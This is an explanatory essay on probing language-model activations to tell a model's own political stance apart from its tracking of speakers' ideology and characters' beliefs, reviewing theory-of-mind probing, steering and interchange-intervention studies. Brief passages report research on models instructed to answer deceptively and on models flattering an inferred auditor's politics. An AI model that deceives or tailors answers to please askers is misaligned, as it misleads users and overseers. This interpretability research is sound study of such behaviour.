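# Telling a language model's own political stance from its tracking of other people's ideology

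## Whose political view a model's internal state records

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that simple classifiers can extract political information from activations, such as the party of a tweet's author or the voting record of a lawmaker the model is imitating. It is much less clear whose political views the activations record, and whether any of those views are the model's own.

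Suppose a model processes a US senator's speech against a carbon tax, and a classifier applied to its activations returns "conservative". At least four different things could lie behind that one word:

- the senator's ideology, meaning the political position of the person who gave the speech, as the model represents it;
- the lean of the text, since opposition to a carbon tax sounds conservative whoever voices it;
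- the view expected of the next speaker, since the model's task is to predict what comes next;
- the model's own stance on carbon taxes.

In most real data the first three match. Conservative senators mostly give conservative speeches, and what follows in the transcript is often more of the same, so a classifier that scores well on such data could be relying on any of them. Only unusual cases distinguish them. If a progressive senator gives the speech because she thinks the tax falls too hard on poor households, the speaker no longer matches the text. The text no longer matches the continuation if a climate activist speaks next. A collection of speeches contains no label at all for the model's own stance. The model might favour a carbon tax if someone asked it plainly, or it might have no stable answer.

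### Reading a property out of the activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, small components that bring in information from other positions in the text. The rest comes from a small network (the MLP) that works on each position separately. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, write this as follows, leaving out some normalisation steps. For layer $\ell$ and head $h$,

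$$x_{\ell,h} = \mathrm{ATTN}_{\ell,h}(P_{\ell,h}\,r_{\ell-1})$$

$$m_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_h Q_{\ell,h}\,x_{\ell,h}, \qquad r_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, $x_{\ell,h}$ is the activation of one head, $P$ maps the stream into the head's smaller space, and $Q$ maps the result back. After the last layer, the model compares $r$ with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a closer match makes that token more likely. Because the stream is a running sum, one vector can carry the senator's party, the tone of the speech and the likely next sentence at once. Some studies use "activation" to mean $r$, and others use it to mean $x_{\ell,h}$.

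A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that someone trains to read a property from these vectors while the model itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no property the standard choice is logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The researcher collects speeches, labels each one ($y=1$ for conservative, $y=0$ for liberal), records the activation $x$, and adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

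$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log\hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\big]$$

This loss penalises confident mistakes most. The fitted $w$ gives a direction in activation space along which the property varies. The procedure uses no information about what the model does with the property. If the labels describe senators, it finds the direction that best predicts those labels.

Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of a cut-off. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe for conservatism gives three conservative speeches the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three liberal ones 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks eight of the nine conservative-liberal pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, the accuracy is five out of six. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 lowers the accuracy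 to a half but leaves the AUC unchanged.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to name the party behind single tweets by members of Congress. The model was right 64.4% of the time, while a probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.945. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model encodes more partisan information than it reports, and adds that many tweets carry no partisan signal, which lowers accuracy without penalising the probe. The second point is only partly right. If a third of the tweets carried no signal and the probe sorted the rest perfectly, its AUC would be about 0.94 and its accuracy about 83%. Such tweets therefore lower accuracy more than AUC, but not by enough to explain 64.4%. Either the model's answers leave out information that a probe can extract, or the prompt was a poor way of asking.

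A probe's high score on its training examples is almost no evidence that it has found a real pattern. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts, half of them on topics that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive. In a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the probes reached 100% accuracy on the training prompts whether the labels were true or randomly shuffled. On prompts held back from training, accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels but was 73–100% with true labels across eight models.

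A low score from a linear probe would not prove that a model lacks a political stance of its own. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information can be present in a form that a linear probe recovers badly.

### Decodable is not the same as used

Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs, to see whether its output changes. Kim and colleagues replace a head's activation $x$ with

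$$x + \alpha\,\hat{\sigma}\,\hat{\theta}$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the direction taken from the probe, $\hat{\sigma}$ the typical spread of the activations and $\alpha$ the strength and sign of the push. To remove a direction completely, one subtracts the activation's component along it: $h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{v})\,\hat{v}$, for a direction $\hat{v}$ of length one.

Such interventions are necessary because a probe can decode a property that plays no part in the model's prediction. For instance, a speech's vocabulary correlates with its author's party, so a probe could recover party from an encoding of topic or tone that no later layer uses as information about party. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, from Elazar and colleagues, which is to find the property's direction with a probe, delete it, and measure how much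 the model's performance changes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe detects and what drives a model's answers. They trained a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then split the model's activations into thousands of components, called features, using a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features). The features that mattered to the probe and those that mattered to the model's answer overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that mattered to both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's reading far more than the shared ones did, so choosing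 features by their effect on the probe would have favored those with less effect on the answers.

Activations can also influence a model's answer when probes barely detect the relevant information in them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count well, but the activations had little effect on the answer.

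A direction can pass the steering test and still record the speaker's politics rather than the model's own. When Tam steered Llama toward the Republican side on the prompt "Medicare for All would", the model continued with an invented quotation attributed to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman. A direction that represents "a conservative is talking" should have this effect. The result shows that the direction can influence output, but it fits a change of speaker at least as well as a change in the model's own stance.

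### Other people's beliefs and the model's own stance

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, and to see that they may differ from one's own. Psychologists have long measured it with the classic false-belief task, which separates what a person knows from what that person thinks somebody else believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) use a version in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. The test question is what Noor thinks is in the pitcher. To answer "oat milk", one has to keep her belief separate from the facts.

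Each statement about the story has two labels. The oracle label is whether the statement is true given all the story's facts, and the protagonist label is whether Noor would believe it. For "the pitcher contains almond milk", the oracle label is yes and the protagonist label is no. If Noor does see the swap, both labels are yes. Because the labels differ in some stories, a researcher can train a separate probe for each. Zhu and colleagues report that both labels are linearly decodable in the model Mistral-7B-Instruct.

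In a political version of this test, the belief that the model attributes to the senator would correspond to Noor's belief, and the model's own stance would correspond to the oracle. But the oracle label comes from the story, which establishes what is in the pitcher, and nothing comparable establishes whether a carbon tax is a good idea. Researchers therefore have to determine the model's own stance some other way before they can use a probe to look for it.

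A model's "own stance" here means the position it takes on a political claim, as measured by a stated procedure, when it has no assigned persona and hasn't been given anyone else's view. The term does not imply inner experience. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that, to the extent that a model has a self, it is the Assistant, the default character shaped by later training, so that character is the natural place to look for the model's own stance.

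The obvious way to measure a model's own political stance, giving it a questionnaire, is unreliable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that a single pass through the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, does not reliably estimate a model's position. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only how the asker was introduced. With no introduction, six models gave answers closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of 500 partisan survey items. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that fell to 14–43%. Some of what looks like a model's own stance is therefore its estimate of what the asker wants to hear, which is another belief it attributes to someone else.

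The first question is whether a language model has a signal for its own endorsement of a political claim, separate from its signal for other people's ideology. The second is whether probing could show that signal if it exists. The model might lack a separate signal for at least two reasons. It might produce its answers from a representation of whoever is likely to be speaking, with "the Assistant" as one more speaker. Or it might have settled answers on particular issues without any common political direction behind them. Probing would give a clear result only with test data for which these possibilities would produce different probe readings.

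### What follows for measuring and correcting bias

A model's activations can suggest a political lean that its answers don't show. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) ran 84 short prompts, some political and some not, through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored its activations along the direction learned from congressional tweets. The answers were balanced, but the average score was 0.169, which is on the Republican side and about twice the average for actual Republican tweets (0.080). Tam traced 68% of the score to a constant inherited from the tweet collection, and most of the individual features' contribution to a single feature that responds to formal, list-like writing, which was more common among Republicans in that collection.

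Correcting a model's political lean is riskier than measuring it, because correction changes the model. Suppose a developer finds the "conservative" direction from the carbon-tax speech and deletes it, hoping to make the model neutral. If that direction represents speakers' politics, deleting it removes information the model needs to summarise a senator's speech fairly, predict her vote or detect that a quotation is out of character. And if the model's own lean doesn't depend on that direction, the deletion won't remove it.

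After Tam removed the partisan direction from Llama, the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", while its completions about repealing Obamacare and packing the Supreme Court kept a left-leaning framing. Tam offers three explanations: the lean may be spread through the model's weights, partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, or later layers may rebuild the signal. A fourth possibility is that the direction had always tracked the politics of people who wrote tweets, and had little to do with the model's own lean on health care.

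The best evidence on whether removing a direction damages a model's knowledge comes from a related case. Frank removed the direction that marks politically sensitive topics from four models. Three then gave accurate answers on subjects they had previously censored. The fourth substituted wrong historical events, with a confabulation rate of 72%. Frank attributes this to an entanglement between factual knowledge and the censorship direction. The 72% figure can't be assumed to apply to a direction that distinguishes liberal from conservative speakers. But the developer in the carbon-tax example would be taking the same kind of risk, because they couldn't know beforehand which of the four models theirs resembles.

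## How probes found a character's beliefs and the facts of a story in one model

The story about Noor and the swapped milk comes from BigToM, a set of 5,000 test items that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues produced in 2023. They had GPT-4 fill in 200 story templates and drew 25 variants from each. In a typical story, the main character has a job and a goal, and sees an object. Something then changes the object, and the character either notices the change or doesn't. Only the sentence about noticing differs between the "true belief" and "false belief" versions.

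Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a short statement and gave the result to the model, with no question and no instruction. Noor's story produces four cases:

| Ending of the story | Statement | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
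| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | true |

The four cases are equally common, so knowing one label doesn't help you guess the other. A probe that had learned only the oracle label would score 50% on the protagonist label.

The researchers mainly studied Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters from Mistral AI, and used DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a model of similar size, for comparison. They recorded the activation of every attention head at the last token of the statement and trained two logistic-regression probes on each head, one per label. Mistral has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 probes for each label.

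### The oracle label was much easier to decode

Probes could read the oracle label from a large number of Mistral's attention heads, in almost every layer except the earliest. When Zhu and colleagues retrained the probes on 100 random splits of the data, those on the ten best heads averaged 97–98% accuracy.

The protagonist label was much harder to find. Most heads did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers passed 80% accuracy on the validation data. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the best of 1,024 probes on a single split will include some that scored well by luck. Over 100 splits, the ten best heads, all in layer 10, averaged between 76.5% and 78.3%.

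Some scores reported as no better than guessing may have been worse. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) reproduced the experiment in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* and found that the original code raised every accuracy below 50% to 50%. They left their own low scores unchanged and attributed them to overfitting in the early layers, but overfitting alone should leave a probe near 50% on new data. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, offers an explanation for scores below 50% on true and false statements about cities. If a balanced data set is small, any accidental pattern in the training data must appear in reverse in the validation data. Suppose the training data has the version of a story where Noor sees the swap and the statement about almond milk is true for her, while the validation data has the version where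 she misses the swap. A probe that has memorised "almond milk, yes" will get the second version wrong. Anyone building a balanced test should keep all versions of a story on the same side of the split.

### Why the protagonist label needs a combination of facts

The balanced design has a second benefit. Let $o$ be the oracle label, and let $c$ be 1 if Noor misses the swap and 0 if she sees it. When she sees it, her label $p$ equals $o$. When she misses it, $p$ is the opposite of $o$. This makes $p$ the exclusive-or of the other two, which is true when exactly one of them is true:

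$$p = o \oplus c$$

No linear probe can compute an exclusive-or from $o$ and $c$ alone. Suppose a probe had weights $w_o$ and $w_c$ and an offset $b$, and answered "yes" when the total was positive. To get all four cases right, it would need

$$w_o + b > 0, \qquad w_c + b > 0, \qquad b < 0, \qquad w_o + w_c + b < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_o + w_c + 2b > 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_o + w_c + 2b < 0$. These contradict each other, so such a probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Logistic regression would usually do worse, because with perfectly balanced data its loss is lowest when both weights are zero. So if a linear probe beats 75%, the activations must contain more than the story's facts and Noor's view of the swap stored separately.

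Mistral's ten best heads beat 75% by only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues used 75% as the baseline in their significance tests, and all ten heads were significantly above it after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The breakdown by type of story is more convincing than the margin. A probe that got three of the four cases right would score 100% on one type of story and 50% on the other, but the best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief ones. The average is also unlikely to hide a weak type that changed from one split to the next. If it did, accuracy on true-belief stories would jump between 50% and 100%, and its 95% confidence interval over 100 splits would be about five points either way. The reported interval is 79.5–82.0%. These heads do seem to carry the combination, but noisily.

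It is less certain whether the combination amounts to Noor's belief. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that linear probes can often decode the exclusive-or of two properties from a language model, even when the model has no obvious reason to combine them. One such pair is whether a text contains the word "true" and whether it contains "banana". One proposed explanation is interference. If a model consistently encodes one property slightly differently when the other is present, a probe can use the difference. The effect may not occur in every model, since one contributor tried another model and got above 90% on each property but no more than 75% on the combination.

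The same thing could happen with Noor. The model might represent that a statement fits the end of the story and also that the story contains "does not see", and the two might interfere. To rule this out, researchers could add stories in which Noor watches the swap but does not see something irrelevant, such as a customer leaving. These stories would still contain "does not see", but her belief about the milk would be correct, so a probe that relied on the interference instead of her belief would get her belief wrong.

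### Steering the answers

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They gave it a story and a question with two options, such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. While the model answered, they shifted the activations of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes along a chosen direction. They also trained a joint probe to sort the activations into all four cases at once. It reached 79% accuracy on the best heads, compared with 25% for guessing. They took the direction for "the protagonist believes this, and it is false" from this probe.

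These results are for Mistral. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model answered correctly in both the true-belief and false-belief versions.

| Direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Toward "the protagonist believes this" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "this is true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
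| Toward "the protagonist believes this, and it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The joint direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories but lowered its accuracy on true-belief ones by ten points. The protagonist direction alone did not help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger oracle signal may overpower it, and the improvement from pushing against the oracle direction is consistent with that.

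But the joint direction has a weakness as evidence, because the exclusive-or argument does not apply to it. Think of the four cases as the corners of a square, with the statement's truth on one axis and Noor's view of the swap on the other. A straight line can cut off any single corner, so a joint probe can identify all four cases from $o$ and $c$ without any combined signal. Zhu and colleagues steered toward the corner where the statement is false and Noor missed the swap. A push in that direction might make the model treat every character as someone who missed the change. That would explain why the score rose on false-belief stories and fell on true-belief ones, though Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in an invalid format. The direction that does require a combined signal had no effect on the answers.

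The results for DeepSeek fit this simpler account. The joint direction raised its false-belief accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered its true-belief accuracy from 0.73 to 0.63. The share of stories with both versions right only went from 0.37 to 0.38, so the model had mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another. Mistral's rise in that share, from 0.31 to 0.58, is harder to explain this way, because a model that treated every character as ignorant would fail the true-belief versions.

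In at least three of the answers that steering corrected and that Zhu and colleagues print, Mistral had described the character's belief correctly without steering but put the wrong option's letter in front of it. In one, a cook named Juan hasn't noticed that a cat has crushed his tomatoes. Mistral chose the letter for "crushed" and then wrote that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect. Some of the improvement from steering may therefore have come from matching beliefs to the right letters.

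The directions carried over to other tasks. Zhu and colleagues took the joint direction from the belief questions and applied it to questions about what the character will do next. Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.40. On ToMi, an older benchmark about people moving objects between containers, it rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. The score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of general knowledge, barely changed, from 57.5% to 57.7%. So the direction isn't tied to one question format, though a direction for "this character missed something" would carry over in the same way.

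### Larger models, further training and changes of wording

Bortoletto and colleagues extended the probing to 12 models. Six were versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each size with and without the extra training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one of them tuned to follow instructions. The researchers probed the residual stream instead of single attention heads.

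The oracle label was again easy to decode. Accuracy approached 100% within the first layers, and even the smallest Pythia model reached 95%. The protagonist label could be decoded only from the intermediate layers, and accuracy depended heavily on the model. Llama-2-13B reached about 80% and Pythia-12B about 60%, a gap that Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to Llama's much larger training set. Chat training helped the smaller models most. At each model's best layer, it added 20 points for the 7-billion version of Llama-2, 11 for the 13-billion version and 5 for the largest. Because chat training changes how well a probe can decode a character's viewpoint, researchers who probe political views have reason to test the base and chat models separately.

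Two controls tested whether the probes were finding patterns by accident because the activations have so many dimensions. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, and the probes kept most of their accuracy when the researchers compressed the activations to a small number of dimensions. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the representations are structured and not the result of spurious correlations. The controls support only part of that conclusion. They make memorisation unlikely, but shuffling the labels also destroys any shortcut that links the text to the label, so a probe that relied on the words "does not see" in some unintended way would fall to chance too.

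Changes in wording affected accuracy on the protagonist label much more than on the oracle label. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, an unrelated second statement, or the words "in the end" generally lowered accuracy on the protagonist label. Only stating Noor's initial belief outright in the story raised it. Accuracy on the oracle label barely changed, falling to about 95% at worst. Some of the drop on the protagonist label may have occurred because the researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. In the printed example of the unrelated statement, that token ends a sentence about a water valve. Noor's beliefs could plausibly be harder to recover there, although accuracy on the oracle label stayed high with the same change.

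The paper's main text shows bare statements such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", but the sample prompts in the appendix have "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". With the longer wording, the protagonist label is whether the whole sentence is true, so an ordinary truth probe could recover it. A political version of the design would have the same problem if it mixed "a carbon tax is harmful" with "the senator believes a carbon tax is harmful".

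Bortoletto and colleagues also found a stronger way to steer. They subtracted the average activation for negative completions of a story from the average for positive ones, and added the difference while the model answered. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. Accuracy increased on both true-belief and false-belief stories, unlike in Zhu's experiment. They interpret the added vector as a shift toward another agent's perspective, but if the positive completions were the correct ones, it could equally be a direction for correct answers. They included a control task with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, to show that steering does no harm elsewhere. Its published scores are identical to those on the true-belief stories for all 12 models, before and after steering. Separate tests are very unlikely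 to give identical scores throughout, so the control needs checking.

Later work has found similar patterns in other kinds of model. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) trained the same pair of probes on models that process video and text. The probes could read the protagonist label from many heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, but from only a small group in Mistral. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) found that the heads most sensitive to theory-of-mind tasks were concentrated in the middle layers, as in Mistral, and that the signal weakened in later layers.

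Evidence from answers alone is more mixed. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models short passages in which someone moves an object while its owner is present or absent. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new locations as the next word. Only 14 models responded reliably to what the owner knew. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy, while people reached 82.7%, and larger models generally did better.

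Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, got a cleaner result from a simpler task. Two characters paint a cup in different colours, a third sees only one of them do it, and the model has to complete a sentence about what colour the third thinks the cup is. The researchers randomised the order of events so that repeating the last colour wouldn't work. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, while three with about 7 billion succeeded whatever the order. One of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 87% overall, but its accuracy varied by 28 points with the order, so it was partly repeating the last colour. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors, but the researchers could test only their answers, because probing requires weights that the developers don't release.

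### The oracle label is not the model's own belief

The "self" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, is the oracle. They argue that the heads carrying the oracle label "reflect its own belief status based on the full information provided". Bortoletto and colleagues also use the term "self (oracle)". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the idea, describing the tested models as able to appreciate that a character's belief differs from their own as omniscient readers.

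This has a reasonable basis. Someone who reads the story and then says the pitcher contains almond milk is stating their own belief about the story. A model that has processed the same text and gives the same answer is in a similar position, and the oracle label is the best available description of what it should answer.

But the researchers never asked the model for its view, and the oracle label would have been the same for any model, even one with no view. The text is the model's only source of information about this pitcher, so nothing in the experiment would lead it to a different belief. A belief of the model's own could differ from what the text states. Suppose a story stated that Paris is in Italy and that its main character thinks Paris is in France. The oracle label for "Paris is in France" would be false, the protagonist label would be true, and the model's general knowledge would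 match the protagonist label. BigToM contains no such conflict, so its oracle probe can't distinguish what the model believes from what the passage states.

The oracle label may not require the model to follow the story. In every story used for the probes, the change takes place, so the true statement always describes the later state. A probe could succeed by checking whether the statement fits the most recent description. In the stories Zhu and colleagues print, the true statement is also usually bad news, such as that the coral is damaged, the projector is off or the oyster is empty. A probe might recognize bad news from the statement alone. Their results on ToMi suggest that bad news isn't the whole explanation, because the events there are neutral and most heads in DeepSeek still carried the oracle label. Recency could still explain those results, because the object's last location is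 also the true one in ToMi. The 95% from a 70-million-parameter Pythia seems more likely to reflect a cue of this kind than firm beliefs of the model's own. Training a probe on the statements without their stories would show how much the bad news contributes, and including stories in which nothing changes would test for recency.

Behavioural results also fit poorly with the idea of a single, stable omniscient view. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked models about the character who moves the object. That character always knows where the object is, as the oracle does, so nothing about the other person should matter. Yet OLMo 2 13B's answers changed with what the other person knew, and with the use of verbs like "thinks", which don't imply that the belief is true. Trott and colleagues had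 found this model to be among the most accurate in their sample.

Steele and colleagues describe the facts of a story and a character's belief as two of several frames under which a model can answer. They take no position on whether any internal state counts as a belief. Their description fits the probe results better, because Mistral carries some information about the facts of the story and some about Noor's view of them, and neither has to be Mistral's own belief.

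Other research comes closer to measuring a model's own beliefs because it uses different labels or stricter criteria. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied four conditions that philosophers have proposed for treating an internal state as a belief. The state should track the truth (accuracy), affect behaviour (use), fit with the model's other beliefs (coherence) and work the same way across subjects (uniformity). Large models did well on accuracy and use, moderately on coherence, and achieved uniformity when the probe's training data was diverse. Zhu's oracle probe meets the accuracy condition within its stories, and there is some evidence of use, since pushing against the probe's direction changed Mistral's answers. The transfer to ToMi is limited evidence of uniformity, and the experiment doesn't test coherence.

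*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict a reasoning model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from activations recorded while the model was still working toward it. This is a different kind of label, because it records the model's answer whether or not that answer is correct. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, but probes that could weigh many positions in the text succeeded in the later layers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. A search for a model's own view of a carbon tax would also need labels taken from the model's answers. It may need more than one linear probe at the last token, which was enough for the story about the milk in Noor's pitcher.

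## Where belief and fact are kept apart inside the model

Mistral's activations carry some information about what Noor believes and some about what is in the pitcher. The model might store the facts and Noor's beliefs separately, each in its own format, or it might store both in the same format and select from them differently depending on the question. Probes could succeed in either case, because probing requires only that the information be recoverable.

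If the model keeps separate records of its own stance and other people's views, a researcher could look for its stance on a carbon tax in the activations at the words of a senator's speech, along a different direction from the senator's view. If it selects from one kind of record, a researcher may be able to tell the two apart only where the model begins to answer. Probes can't show which of these happens, so researchers have turned to swapping parts of a model's activations and watching how its answers change.

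### How a model looks back at the story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, it gets to "coffee" in four steps:

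1. The model tags each character, object and drink with its place in the order. Bob, the jar and the beer are each "first" of their kind, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second". The researchers call these tags ordering IDs.
2. By layers 33–38, the activation at the word "coffee" holds copies of Carla's tag and the cup's tag, along with the drink's own tag. This binds the three together.
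3. When the question arrives, the model copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and brings back the drink's tag, "second".
4. The last token holds that tag from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are both lookbacks. The copy at the last token works like a pointer in a computer program, and the copy at the earlier word works like the address it points to.

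The evidence comes from interchange interventions, in which the researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as their account predicts. In one test, the original prompt is the story above, so the model answers "coffee". In the other prompt, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. When the researchers copied the last token's activation from the tea story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both prompts, but it is the first drink in the original story, as tea is in the other. The copied activation must therefore have carried something like "the first drink" rather than the word "tea".

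Visibility changes what the model can retrieve. The prompt instructs the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no way of knowing something, so that is the correct answer when the question is what Carla believes Bob's jar contains. If the story adds that Carla can see Bob's actions, the answer becomes "beer". Prakash and colleagues attribute the change to a further lookback: the model tags the sentence about visibility and later uses a copy of the tag to retrieve information about Bob. Replacing that sentence's activations was enough to change the answer between layers 10 and 23, and replacing those of the question and answer tokens was enough after layer 31. In between, the researchers had to replace both, which makes sense if the lookback needs two matching copies of the tag. Because the stories had only two characters, they couldn't establish exactly what the lookback retrieves.

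On this account, the model records who did what and works out Carla's beliefs only when a question requires them. That may be one reason Zhu and colleagues found a much weaker signal for the protagonist label than for the oracle label, since their prompts ended with a statement rather than a question.

But the drink stories can't show how a model separates belief from fact. Each container holds only one drink, so Carla either knows what it is or doesn't, and she never has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, which does include false beliefs. They ran their interventions on 80 samples that the model had answered correctly, so their account describes only how the model succeeds.

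### The stored colour and the switch that selects it

Steele and colleagues, whose painted-cup task tested when models can infer a belief, also studied direct conflicts between belief and reality: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They randomised the order of the two sentences and asked the model to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". Base models tended to repeat the last colour mentioned, so the researchers gave them a few worked examples first. The models then completed the belief sentence correctly 82–100% of the time. They usually completed "The cup is" with the real colour.

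To find out where the separation happens, the researchers swapped a small part of an activation instead of the whole vector. Let $h$ be an activation from one prompt and $h_{\text{donor}}$ the matching activation from a prompt with a different colour. The swap is

$$h' = h + RR^\top(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

where the columns of $R$ are a few directions of length one at right angles to each other. Together they define a subspace. Inside it, $h'$ equals the donor's activation, and everywhere else it equals the original. A search procedure called Distributed Alignment Search adjusts $R$, while the model stays fixed, until the swap changes the answer to the donor's colour as reliably as possible.

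Steele and colleagues trained one subspace at the colour word to change the answer about Anna's belief, then used it on the answer about reality. They reported its effect on the reality answer as a share of its effect on the belief answer, after subtracting the effect of a random subspace from both. For example, if swapping the trained subspace changes every belief answer and 90% of reality answers, while swapping a random one changes 3% of both, the share is $(0.90-0.03)/(1-0.03)$, or about 0.90. The measured shares were between 0.87 and 0.95. The part of the activation that controls the colour, which the researchers call a value slot, therefore works almost the same way for a belief as for a fact and does not encode whose colour it is.

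This result is less surprising than it may sound, because we would expect a model to represent the word "blue" in much the same way whether it follows "Anna believes" or "in reality". The prompt also contains two colours at two positions, so "two entries in a shared format" seems a more accurate description than "one store".

A belief can also fill the slot without anyone stating it. If Anna sees Ben paint the cup blue but misses someone repainting it red, the model has to infer that she thinks it is blue. In base models, subspaces trained on stated beliefs could control inferred ones, and the reverse, at 0.74–0.97 of their own range. But only inferred beliefs depended on visibility. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the answer about 99% of the time, while adding a sentence about visibility to a stated belief almost never did. If this result carried over to politics, the model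 would represent a senator's stated opposition to a carbon tax much like opposition it inferred from her party, once it had worked out the position, though it would have reached the two differently.

The separation between belief and reality appeared at the last token of the question. The researchers copied a small subspace from the last token of a prompt asserting a belief about a different object in a different colour, such as a green hat, into the last token of the neutral question about the cup. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. The reverse swap, from a prompt about reality, changed an answer about Anna's belief to "red", the cup's actual colour. Both swaps worked in 100% of cases, and the model never answered with the donor prompt's colour, as it would have if the subspace had carried a colour. Steele and colleagues call such a subspace a router,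 because it selects which entry the model reads out.

The router for belief and the router for reality are largely separate. Used on the wrong question, each had little effect:

| Model | Value slot's effect on the other question | Router on its own question | Larger effect of a router on the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
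| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The first three rows are the main results, where the wrong router recovered at most 0.16. For the additional Qwen runs, the paper reports at most 0.28, close to the 0.30 that the researchers had set as the highest value they would count as separate. The separation is therefore much clearer in Mistral and OLMo than in Qwen.

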